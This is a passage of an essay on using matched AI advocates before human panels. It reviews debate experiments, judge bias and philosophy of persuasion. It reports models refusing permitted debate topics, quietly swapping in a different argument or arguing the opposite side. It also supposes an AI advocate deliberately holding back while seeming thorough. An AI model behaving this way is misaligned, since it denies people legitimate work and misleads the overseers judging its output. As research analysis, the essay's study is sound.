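*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, concentrates on a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers were given GPT-4's answers to similar questions and had about 20 minutes to research each one online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many had found nothing that directly contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. But in a specialised subject, people who don't know what to look for will often find nothing. An adjudicator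 researching an advocate's claims about the history of hereditary rank could easily make the same mistake, although, unlike these participants, she would have an opposing advocate to tell her where to look.

This research also raises the question of what a hearing should be compared with. In most of the experiments, the researchers had the lone AI system argue for a wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thought correct, and a capable one would usually be right about factual matters. In 2026 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or any similar method gave human judges better results than this kind of advice from a leading model. On purely factual questions, a panel might do better by asking one good AI system for its honest opinion than by listening to two argue. But the panel would have to trust that system, and the people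 whose share of the future was at stake might have good reason not to trust it.

### Questions with known answers

Even when debate helped, many judges still chose the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by human judges in the three experiments that compared debate with a single AI system. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would average 50 percent.

| Experiment | Before or without debate | After debate | Before or without a consultant | After a consultant |
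|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (hidden story, verified quotations) | 60 | 88 | 60 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues (claims about COVID-19) | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues (unfamiliar science and technology) | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

After a debate, judges still answered wrongly 12 percent of the time in the first experiment, 30 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why, though verified quotations and trained judges probably explain some of the first experiment's lower error rate. None of these studies used advocates with superhuman abilities, and both sides had limited space to argue, so judges might do better or worse in longer debates with better advocates. Rhetorical devices might also sway judges for reasons unrelated to the truth.

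Every question in these experiments had a factual answer that the researchers knew, because they needed one to score the judges. Carro and colleagues considered using questions on which people have strong personal views, but decided against it because such questions often have no agreed answer. An experiment could show that a debate had changed people's minds about them, but not whether the change was an improvement.

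The results therefore apply mainly to the factual part of a panel's decision, where an opposing advocate would probably help. Judges might find the moral part easier, because they don't need specialist knowledge to understand what suffering is, or harder, because neither advocate can settle it by producing a document.

Irving and colleagues suggested a way to study such questions without knowing the answers. Researchers could pick a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to show a known bias, and test whether longer debates reduce it. For example, some panels could rule on granting the doctrine's adherents their one percent, and others on taking it away. If the wording affects the verdicts, a good debate should narrow the difference between the two groups.

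## Is matching the advocates' capabilities enough for a fair hearing?

A fair hearing can mean that each side has the same chance to argue, that the right side usually wins, or that mistakes do not fall mostly on one side. Matching the advocates' capabilities is meant to give each side the same chance to argue, but it can't guarantee a correct verdict or an even spread of mistakes, because both also depend on the people who judge. In practice, even the chance to argue may be unequal, since an AI system can be much better at defending some views than others.

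### Three kinds of fairness

Lawyers call an equal chance to argue "equality of arms". In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that each party to a private dispute must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case and evidence, without a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent. The company in that case said a bank had orally agreed to give it credit. Only two people had been at the meeting, one for each side, and the Dutch courts had let only the bank's representative testify. The European Court found this unfair.

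A fair trial also requires an impartial court. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights described equality of arms as one feature of a fair trial. Its *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) treats impartiality, which normally means the absence of prejudice or bias, as a separate requirement. The guide cites a Bulgarian case in which the court trying a man was also the defendant in his claim for damages. The panel in the imagined hearing has a similar conflict of interest, because its members have a stake in exclusion, and two excellent advocates would not remove it.

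A hearing can also be fair in the sense of being accurate, meaning that the panel tends to admit value systems that deserve a share and exclude those that don't.

People may also care about who suffers from the mistakes. A hearing spreads its errors evenly if the panel is as likely to exclude a value system that deserves admission as to admit one that just as clearly deserves exclusion. Organisers might prefer to make wrongful exclusion less likely, for example by requiring ten votes out of twelve to exclude. They would be making that choice openly, whereas a hidden leaning in the panel makes the errors uneven without anyone having chosen it.

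A hearing can be fair in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose two brilliant advocates spoke for a day each and the panel then tossed a coin. Both sides would have had an equal chance to argue and the errors would fall evenly, but the merits would have had no influence on the verdict. A wise panel that heard only one side might reach the right verdict more often than the coin, but the unheard side would have good reason to complain.

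### A model of the verdict

A simple model helps to separate the influences on an adjudicator's vote. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of her chance of voting to admit divided by her chance of voting to exclude:

log-odds of admission = w·m + (sA − sB) + b

Here m is the merit of the value system, positive if it deserves admission and negative if it deserves exclusion, and w is how well the adjudicator can track that merit. sA is the skill of the advocate for admission, and sB is the skill of the advocate for exclusion. The last term, b, is the judge tilt, a systematic leaning toward one side for reasons unrelated to merit, and it is positive when it favours admission. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 percent chance of admission, 1 means 73 percent, and −1 means 27 percent.

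Matching the advocates makes sA − sB zero, which leaves w·m + b. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctrine of the suffering lower class deserves exclusion, so m = −1. If the adjudicator tracks the merits well (w = 1) and has no tilt (b = 0), the log-odds are −1 and she has a 27 percent chance of voting to admit it. If she can barely follow the dispute (w = 0.2) and leans slightly towards admission (b = 0.35), the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15 and the chance is 54 percent. Her risk of a false admission has doubled, even though the advocates are still equally matched.

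The table also includes the reverse case, a value system (m = 1) that deserves admission as clearly as the doctrine deserves rejection. The advocates are equally skilled in every row.

| How well she tracks the merits (w) | Judge tilt (b) | Chance of false admission (m = −1) | Chance of false exclusion (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 34% | 21% |
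| 0.2 | 0.35 | 54% | 37% |

An adjudicator who is worse at judging the merits makes both kinds of error more often, but the two remain equally common. If she favors one side, one kind of error becomes more common than the other.

With a doctrine this repugnant, the tilt is more likely to favour exclusion. Suppose its opponents have misdescribed it and it deserves admission (m = 1), but the adjudicator's revulsion gives her a tilt of −1.5. Even if she tracks the merits well, she has a 62 percent chance of voting to exclude it.

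A large panel can correct some errors by voting, but not a bias that all its members share. Suppose admission needs seven of the twelve votes and the members vote independently. If every member's chance of voting to admit rises from 27 to 54 percent, the panel's chance of admitting the doctrine rises from about 2 percent to about 49 percent.

The model is much too simple to predict real verdicts. Nobody can measure merits on a scale like this, and the terms probably affect each other. Making both advocates more capable might raise w, because each would be better at exposing the other's errors, as seems to have happened in some of the debate experiments. But it might lower w if the dispute became too complicated for the adjudicator to follow.

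### Rhetoric that works on judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far presentation alone can move human judges. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use all the evidence in the story but could not invent any. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and picked the side they believed.

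In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four rhetorical devices:

- giving more reasons and detail than necessary
- using technical or legal jargon
- relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma
- building later arguments around the facts that the side had presented first

The side that spoke first won 66.9 percent of the votes when it used a device and 49.7 percent when its opponent did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using a device. In log-odds the shift was 0.366, close to the tilt of 0.35 in the invented example. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which devices worked.

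The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller than this. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if the device won over at least one of them and put off none. But a capable advocate could also test its arguments on simulated judges, so this may be a fair picture of what such an advocate could do. Puzzlingly, the first speaker won 70.8 percent of the votes when neither side used a device, slightly more than when it used one itself. The devices therefore seem to have helped mainly the second speaker, but only 72 people read the debates without devices, so this could be due to chance.

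In each debate, at most one side used a device. Matched advocates would presumably both use them, and the effects might cancel out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges respond to things other than the merits than that matching fails. The effects would not cancel if a device suited one side better. For example, advocates for a doctrine with centuries of scholarship behind it can draw on plenty of learned vocabulary, while their opponents' case may rest on plain statements about pain.

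Noticing the rhetoric did not help judges much. About 30 percent of those who read a rewritten debate correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device. They voted for that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Half of the devices served the side telling the truth, so distrusting whoever used one was not a good way to tell who was right. Judges who had experience judging debates or were familiar with the device did not reliably do better either.

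### Who speaks first

Even when the advocates are equally capable, one of them has to speak first, and the order may affect the verdict. In the same experiment, 63 percent of judges were right when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, compared with 41 percent when it spoke second. In the debates without devices, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. The first speaker won 70.8 percent of the votes in those debates. If that share came entirely from speaking first, the tilt would be about 0.9. In the invented example, a tilt of that size towards admission would raise the chance of a false admission from 27 to 47 percent, even for an adjudicator who tracks the merits well.

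That probably overstates what is known, because Liu and colleagues never reversed the speaking order within a story. The side with the truth always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done better because two of the stories were easier. However, the six AI judges also read the debates without devices, and they did better on the stories where that side spoke second (8 right out of 12, against 5). This suggests those stories were not obviously harder, though people and AI systems may find different things difficult.

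AI judges may favour the last speaker instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate each other on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. It could reply to the first speaker in every round, and the first speaker couldn't reply to its final statement. The debaters in the detective experiment also took turns, but people favoured the first speaker. An organiser who wanted to correct for speaking order would therefore find it hard to know which side to help.

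The detective experiment is also a warning about w. Overall, only about 52 percent of its judges picked the real culprit, and the figure was about the same for the debates without devices. With equally capable advocates who had equal access to the evidence, the judges did no better than chance. Most earlier experiments with human judges had better results, so these stories may have been unusually hard. The researchers chose as the rival suspect the innocent character whom the stories' readers most often suspected. But a hearing about a real value system might be hard in the same way, since people would need one only if the wrong answer looked plausible.

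### Arguing against one's own view

Two copies of the same model would still be unevenly matched if the model argued better for some views than for others. Carro and colleagues tested for this in a 2025 experiment. They asked four models 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times, then reworded it and asked again, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer. Each model then debated the others, defending both answers at different times.

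All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answer, but the size of the difference varied. In the debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 were about equally persuasive when each agreed with its assigned answer. Claude did much worse overall because its persuasiveness fell more when it disagreed. Matching these two models on their sincere arguments would therefore have produced an unequal contest whenever one of them had to argue for an answer it rejected.

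In the imagined hearing, that would usually be the advocate for admission. Nearly any commercial model would presumably say, if asked, that people should not suffer for the glory of their rulers. If the same model argued both sides, one copy would be arguing against its own view.

However, the advantage may have come from the judge rather than the debaters. The judge, an older Claude model, favoured the same answer about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which debater defended it. Some answers may have been easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role. The four debaters also had similar priorities. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise. If the judge shared these priorities, it would tend to side with whichever debater defended the view they all held.

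Another result fits this explanation. A version of GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite answers. It tended to rate the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the models argued well against their own views and still lost, the likely reason is that the judge disagreed with the position they were arguing. In the equation, the advantage would then be part of b rather than sA − sB, so better matching could not remove it. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether a human panel would respond the same way.

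### Advocates that won't argue

A model may also decline to defend a view at all. In *InspireDebate* (2025), a small version of Meta's Llama model refused to argue for abandoning marriage, an ordinary debate topic. The researchers blame the safety training that teaches models to avoid controversial content. The problem largely disappeared in versions that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning.

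Leading models differ greatly in their willingness to argue for extreme positions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to do so on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. Newer models may behave differently, and a company might make an exception for a formal hearing. But if the doctrine of the suffering lower class counted as extreme, its adherents could have a vigorous advocate or none at all, depending on which company's model the organisers used.

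Giving both sides the same model would make this worse. The advocate for exclusion would argue as well as it could, while the advocate for admission would refuse to argue. It might even argue for the other side, as GPT-5.2 often did when researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories.

At least the panel would notice an outright refusal. The 2025 study by Kowal and colleagues also counted replies that neither refused nor tried to persuade. In one example, the researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-32b to argue for deceiving minors online to exploit them, and it instead described how police use fake profiles to catch people who do this. An advocate for the doctrine could make a similar substitution by defending a harsh religious discipline that any member may leave, when the adherents want a hereditary class that can't leave. The panel might then admit something nobody had proposed, or reject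 the doctrine while believing it had heard the best case for it.

A refusal to defend a view may be welcome in an ordinary chatbot, but it is a judgement that the view is indefensible. If an AI advocate refuses during a hearing, the company that built it has made part of the decision before the panel hears anything.

### Cases that take longer to explain

Equal time does not always give both sides an equal chance to make their case. Suppose each advocate has an hour. The advocate for admission can quote, in ten seconds, a religious law that lets members of the lower class leave. To show that almost nobody manages to leave, the advocate for exclusion has to explain the travel permits, the debts and the treatment of people who tried. That might take half an hour, and the panel would need much longer to check it. Another point could favor the advocate for exclusion, who can say "These people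 want others to suffer" in a few seconds, while the advocate for admission might need a long account of the adherents' theology to explain what they mean by suffering.

Making both advocates faster does not solve this, because the panel still has to read and check what they say. The extra speed may even help the side whose case consists of many short claims, since AI systems appear to persuade largely by making a lot of claims. The panel's initial knowledge probably matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Few panel members would know much about an unfamiliar doctrine, so any remaining difference in skill between the advocates might have more influence than usual.

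Some true conclusions are harder to demonstrate than others. In the detective experiment, every story used the same format, but accuracy ranged from 29 percent to 72 percent across stories. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. The difference was largest in a story about a stolen necklace, in which the decisive clue was heel marks in a carpet. In that story, 85 percent of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25 percent of those who relied on something else. Many in the second group relied on the size of a colonel's pockets.

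These comparisons involve small groups, and the judges who relied on physical evidence may have been more careful in other ways. Even so, people can probably judge the merits better when the better case has something concrete to show. That could put the advocate for exclusion at a disadvantage, because the doctrine's future victims can't testify. The advocate has no injuries to show the panel and has to argue from predictions, while the adherents can appear in person and look sincere.

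The legal test in the Dombo Beheer case requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage, which doesn't have to mean equal time. An organiser could give more time to the side whose case takes longer to explain. But to decide how much more, the organiser would have to judge how good each case is, which is the panel's job.

### One supplier for both sides

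If a single company supplies both advocates, it influences the strength of each case. Companies already try to shape their models' moral character. In introducing the constitution that guides its model Claude, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". That is a reasonable aim for an assistant, but two copies of Claude arguing opposite sides would share the same company's idea of virtue. They would also tend to have the same blind spots. If neither copy knew about an important piece of evidence, their competition could not bring it out.

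A company could also weaken one advocate on purpose. It might have a commercial or political interest in the verdict, or want to avoid headlines about its model defending cruelty. The panel would struggle to detect this, because a fluent but second-rate case looks much like a good one to people who don't know what it leaves out.

A legal case from Virginia shows what can happen when one party has influence over both advocates. In 1924 the state passed a law that let it sterilise people it considered genetically unfit. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, Albert Priddy, who ran a state institution known as the Colony, arranged a test case because he wanted to be sure the law would survive a challenge. He chose Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old whose foster parents had had her committed after she became pregnant, by her account through rape. Her formal protections included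 notice of the operation, a guardian, an experienced lawyer and appeals that reached the United States Supreme Court. The Colony's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, cited several of these safeguards as evidence that the law was fair.

Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, supported sterilisation and had sat on the Colony's board. According to the Library of Virginia's *Buck v Bell*, Priddy assigned Whitehead to defend her. The Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Buck v. Bell*, an online exhibit at the University of Virginia, adds that Priddy, Whitehead and Strode had known one another for many years. Strode had drafted the sterilisation law.

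At the trial, Strode called more than a dozen witnesses, including four supposed experts in eugenics, the movement to improve humanity through selective breeding. Whitehead called none, and nobody told the court about the rape. Whitehead's brief to the Supreme Court was less than half as long as Strode's and conceded that Buck was "feebleminded". Encyclopedia Virginia quotes the legal historian Paul Lombardo, who wrote that a bystander might have seen "two lawyers working for Dr. Priddy and none for Carrie Buck". The DNA Learning Center's *Irving Whitehead, still image with audio* says that Whitehead colluded with Strode. After losing, Whitehead proudly told the board that the case was in the best possible shape to go to the Supreme Court.

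The Supreme Court upheld the law by 8 votes to 1 in May 1927, and the Colony sterilised Buck that October. Historians have found evidence that neither Buck nor her daughter had any mental illness. The daughter made her school's honour roll before she died at eight. States sterilised almost 28,000 Americans in the decade after the decision, compared with 8,515 in the two decades before it.

The two lawyers looked reasonably well matched on credentials, but Buck lacked a lawyer who wanted her to win. A company that supplied both AI advocates for a hearing would be in much the same position as Priddy. It could test them both, publish equal scores, and still have one of them hold back. This could be harder to notice than Whitehead's failure to call witnesses, because an AI advocate could hold back and still fill hundreds of pages.

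Buck never had an equal advocate, so her case doesn't show that equal advocates can produce an unjust verdict. A loyal lawyer might still have lost. Sixteen states had sterilization laws by 1917, and much of the press welcomed the decision, so the judges may already have leaned towards the Colony. But the diagnosis was false, and a lawyer trying to win could have challenged it.

### Why matching still helps

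These objections don't make unequal advocates a better choice, because almost all of them apply with unequal advocates too, and the contest is then unfair as well. An adjudicator who has a weak grasp of the merits and leans towards one side would still have both problems.

The invented example supports this reply. When the advocates are equal, the adjudicator who tracks the merits well has a 27 percent chance of wrongly admitting the doctrine. A skill advantage of 1 for the advocate for admission raises that chance to 50 percent. For the adjudicator who tracks the merits badly and leans towards admission, the same advantage raises it from 54 to 76 percent. Matching matters especially when the dispute is hard to follow. A skill advantage of 1 cancels out merits of −1 at w = 1, but merits of −5 at w = 0.2.

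Differences between models can be large. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, o3 won 80 percent of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the debaters made their statements simultaneously and took turns defending each answer. That figure probably excludes ties, which must have been common because the judge so often favoured the same answer whoever defended it. Still, both models came from leading companies within the same few months, and a group that could afford only an old or small model might face a much bigger gap.

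Matching also has some value even when it doesn't change the verdict. The European Court's guide stresses that appearances matter because courts must inspire confidence in the public and in the accused. People who lose nearly everything they care about are more likely to accept the decision if their advocate was as good as their opponents'.

Equal advocates do not always give the most accurate hearing. If organisers knew that a panel leaned towards exclusion by 1.5, they could cancel the lean by giving the advocate for admission a skill advantage of 1.5. The hearing would then be more accurate than one with equal advocates, and its errors would fall evenly on both sides. But the organisers would need to know the size and direction of the lean, and if they got the direction wrong, they would double it. They would also usually belong to the majority that proposed the exclusion, so the other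 side would have little reason to trust their estimate. Equal advocates are therefore the better default, provided that organisers compare how well each one argues its assigned side rather than how capable it is in general.

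## Should an adjudicator accept an argument she cannot answer?

Even if the organisers match the advocates well, an adjudicator may hear an argument for a repugnant conclusion and find no flaw in the argument. For example, the advocate for admission might argue that the members of the suffering lower class would never exist unless the doctrine's adherents created them, and that their lives would be hard but still worth living. The advocate could then say that giving someone a life worth living does not wrong her, so the doctrine wrongs nobody. This argument draws on what philosophers call the non-identity problem. They still disagree about which step is mistaken, if any, so an adjudicator is unlikely to settle the question in an afternoon.

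When an adjudicator cannot answer an argument, how far she should move towards its conclusion depends on how easily the advocate could have made an equally convincing case for something false, though many people would say she should accept the conclusion or at least move towards it.

### Being persuaded as evidence

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the value systems that come before panels are acceptable and the rest are abhorrent. A weak advocate for admission persuades the panel in 60 percent of cases when the system is acceptable and in 10 percent when it is abhorrent. Out of 100 systems, the advocate succeeds with 12 of the 20 acceptable ones and 8 of the 80 abhorrent ones. Since 12 of those 20 successes are for acceptable systems, the chance that a system is acceptable rises from 20 percent to 60 percent when this advocate persuades the panel.

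An overwhelming advocate persuades the panel to accept 98 percent of the acceptable systems and 90 percent of the abhorrent ones. The panel therefore accepts about 20 acceptable systems and 72 abhorrent ones, so a system it accepts has only about a 21 percent chance of being acceptable. The panel feels just as convinced as before, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the system is acceptable.

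The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

odds after persuasion = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 4. The weak advocate's likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, which makes the odds 6 to 4. The overwhelming advocate's ratio is 98 ÷ 90, or about 1.09, so the odds stay close to 1 to 4.

| Advocate | Likelihood ratio of success | Chance the system is acceptable if the advocate succeeds | Chance if the advocate fails |
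|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Overwhelming | 1.09 | 21% | 5% |

The better an advocate is at persuading people regardless of merit, the less evidence its success provides that its case is good. Its failures are more informative, because a case that even an overwhelming advocate can't persuade people to accept is probably very bad. But if the panel voted by whether it felt persuaded, the stronger advocate would nearly eliminate false exclusions while raising false admissions from 8 to 72.

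An advocate's skill is harmful when it works equally well for good and bad cases. If a more skilled advocate instead persuaded the panel to accept 98 percent of acceptable systems but still only 10 percent of abhorrent ones, the chance that an accepted system was acceptable would rise to 71 percent.

Real adjudicators would not know these percentages, because nobody has a list of value systems with agreed verdicts to test advocates on. In experiments on factual questions, AI systems that argued alone and were free to invent evidence moved undecided people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them, and listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. That suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1.

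However, an adjudicator often has more to go on than feeling convinced. She is much less likely to accept a false claim if she checks a quotation against the original or works through a short calculation. She could ask for evidence that the lives of the lower class would be worth living, but she can't check in the same way whether giving someone such a life can wrong them.

### When an equally strong opponent replies

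When a second advocate argues for exclusion, the panel's opinion also reflects how well the case withstood that advocate's attacks. If the second advocate can expose the flaws in bad cases more often than it can discredit good ones, a case that survives is more likely to be sound.

The debate experiments give a rough idea of how much this might help. Khan and colleagues' trained judges, with access to verified quotations, were right 88 percent of the time. If a panel were that accurate about both acceptable and abhorrent systems, 65 percent of the systems it admitted would be acceptable, compared with 20 percent of all systems in the example. At the 57.6 percent accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured when judges had less help, only 25 percent of admitted systems would be acceptable. Even at 88 percent accuracy, about a third of admitted systems would be abhorrent, because abhorrent systems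 outnumber acceptable ones in the example. These judges were answering factual questions, so the figures may be too optimistic for moral ones.

Two strong advocates can also leave a listener no wiser. Scott Alexander describes this happening to him in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and for several more rounds he agreed with whichever side he had read last.

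Reading other cranks finally helped him. Several of their theories seemed practically proven but contradicted each other. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments that convinced him had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. An adjudicator could likewise discover that she is gullible about a subject if she found the cases for several incompatible doctrines equally convincing.

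### Holding firm

Alexander concludes that if an advocate can make a false argument sound just as convincing as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he started with. For example, he would listen to a new theory of the Bronze Age, agree that it made complete sense, and still refuse to believe it. He mostly limits this policy to subjects he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also speculates that clever people who have never suffered for believing a bad argument are easier to recruit into terrorism. If so, choosing a panel for intelligence alone could be a mistake.

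But Alexander could fall back on the view of professional archaeologists, which is a better guide than an adjudicator's own moral opinions. Hers may come mainly from her upbringing. Alexander notes that people protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird, and that in some circles denying astrology sounds weird. In a society built on hereditary rank, it might have sounded weird to say that a lower class should not suffer for its rulers.

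The philosopher G. E. Moore had a different reason for rejecting an argument without finding its flaw. Bertrand Russell's sceptical reasoning implied that Moore did not know for certain that the object in front of him was a pencil. In *Four Forms of Scepticism*, Moore replied that this reasoning depended on four assumptions, and that he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than he was of any one of them. He therefore reversed the argument, since if the conclusion is false and follows from the assumptions, at least one of them must be false.

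An adjudicator can do the same with the argument about the lower class. Suppose she thinks each of its three premises is 90 percent likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent. But she is 99 percent sure that the doctrine would wrong the lower class. If the argument is valid, these estimates can't both be right, because the premises can't be more likely to all be true than the conclusion that follows from them. Under Moore's approach, she would revise whichever estimate she is less sure of, which she can do without knowing which premise is false. She still has to listen to the argument, because she needs to hear the premises to compare them with her conviction.

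This reasoning is only as good as her grounds for being 99 percent sure. Moore could test his belief in the pencil by picking it up and writing with it, but a moral conviction has no comparable test. A slaveholder who was sure that slavery was fine could have used the same reasoning to reject every argument for abolition. William Lycan quotes a critic who complains that this kind of thinking "favors the sentiments of conservative defenders of the status quo". *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes that common-sense beliefs are more plausible than philosophical claims, and that judgements about particular cases should prevail over conflicting general principles.

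Jeremy Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of his 2018 book, defends a stronger position. He counts someone as open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become less confident when she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be willing to do this, because they can know that something is true even though they can't fault an argument against it. Most people, for example, know that things move despite Zeno's ancient arguments that motion is impossible. People who know that something is true also know that an argument against it is misleading, and Fantl thinks they should disregard arguments they know to be misleading. He applies this to controversial subjects too, and thinks a person doesn't need to be an expert in ethics to know that certain acts are horribly wrong.

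He even thinks that amateurs can sometimes hold on to their knowledge more easily than experts. An amateur can tell herself that an argument would look strong to her because she doesn't understand the subject, and that an expert could probably find the mistake. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur protects her in this way. One of Ballantyne's worries, according to Fantl, is that an expert who found no flaw should lose confidence, so the amateur should too.

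The amateur's defence is weaker at a hearing because an expert is present. The advocate for exclusion has read far more than the panel and has a strong incentive to look for a flaw. Fantl accepts that an amateur may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert could not expose a flaw. So if the advocate for exclusion has no good answer, the adjudicator should take the argument more seriously than if she had met it alone. She should still allow that this advocate may be holding back, or may have explained the flaw without her understanding it.

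Fantl's view also makes it awkward to sit on a panel with a closed mind. He allows that people may engage with an argument they have already ruled out, for instance to understand the person making it. But he worries that hiding this attitude is deceptive, since people may reasonably not want a discussion with someone who has no interest in learning from them. The doctrine's adherents would take part on the understanding that they could win. An adjudicator who has decided that nothing could change her mind should tell them, and probably should not be on the panel.

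The organisers face a similar problem. Fantl argues that you can't consistently defend inviting a speaker to a university while granting that you know the speech is false and demeaning. By the same reasoning, people who hold a hearing on the doctrine admit they don't yet know that it deserves nothing.

Fantl's principle is also little help to someone who isn't sure whether she knows. He says so, and compares the principle to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty. The rule is true, but a person who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill someone by following it.

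Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), refused to argue about whether a government might be right to have an innocent man executed for the sake of good consequences. She complained that English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick had left this question open. Of anyone who really thought in advance that it was open, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She was gentler about people who faced the choice in real life, whom she considered merely tempted. She also suspected that discussing far-fetched emergencies makes people readier to approve of similar acts when there is no emergency. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* reads her remark as a reason to exclude people who think the question is open from philosophical discussion, but in her text the execution is what should be excluded from consideration.

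An adjudicator would be abandoning her job if she refused to argue, and an AI advocate doesn't show a corrupt mind by making the case the organisers assigned it. But the adjudicator could borrow Anscombe's view that some acts are unjust whatever their consequences, and so decline to weigh the rulers' glory against the suffering. She would still have to decide whether the doctrine fits that description. Anscombe was talking about punishing a man who is clearly understood to be innocent, whereas the panel would have to establish that the lower class would suffer and couldn't leave. The adherents might have good evidence that their opponents had misdescribed them.

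Anscombe also thought it unlikely that a society's conventional standards would all be decent, and she thought it good for people to suspect that they may be hopelessly wrong about something essential.

### Listening

In *On Liberty* (1859), a classic defence of hearing people out, John Stuart Mill argues that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute. He accepts that people may feel sure, but objects to their deciding a question for others without letting them hear the opposing case. He thinks this is most dangerous when people call the opinion immoral, because that is when one generation makes the mistakes that horrify the next.

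Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgements, for example when they impose taxes or go to war. He replies that people may act on an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. This is a good argument for holding a hearing before excluding anyone, but it doesn't imply that the panel must admit whatever it can't refute.

Mill says that someone who can't refute the reasons on the other side, and doesn't even know what they are, "has no ground for preferring either opinion" and should suspend judgement. An adjudicator who has studied the opposing case for days is in a better position, because she knows those reasons even if she can't refute them. Suspending judgement is also less neutral in a vote than in private life. If excluding a doctrine takes ten votes out of twelve, three members who suspend judgement are enough to admit it.

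Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those "who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them. An AI advocate may do its utmost without believing anything it says, but Mill would presumably still have preferred one to none. He thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could invent. He also thought that very few people can judge a question well when only one side has an advocate.

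The weakest part of Mill's case, when applied to a hearing, is his confidence that wrong opinions gradually yield to facts and arguments. He was writing about human speakers and a debate that never ends. An overwhelming advocate may make wrong opinions as persuasive as right ones. And if the verdict is permanent, later generations can't correct it.

### Ruling out evidence in advance

The dogmatism paradox shows what goes wrong when someone takes resistance to arguments too far. Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. If you know that your car is in the car park, any evidence that it is somewhere else must be misleading, because it points to a false conclusion. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading. Each step looks reasonable,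 but together they lead to the absurd result that you can ignore a reliable colleague who says he saw a car just like yours being towed away, and even a call from the towing company.

Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that seemed to justify ignoring it. After your colleague's report, you may no longer know where your car is, in which case you no longer know that the report is misleading. An adjudicator might likewise begin the hearing certain that the doctrine is cruel and that anything its advocate says will be misleading. If the advocate then produces records of thousands of people leaving the lower class freely, the adjudicator can't use her earlier certainty to dismiss the records.

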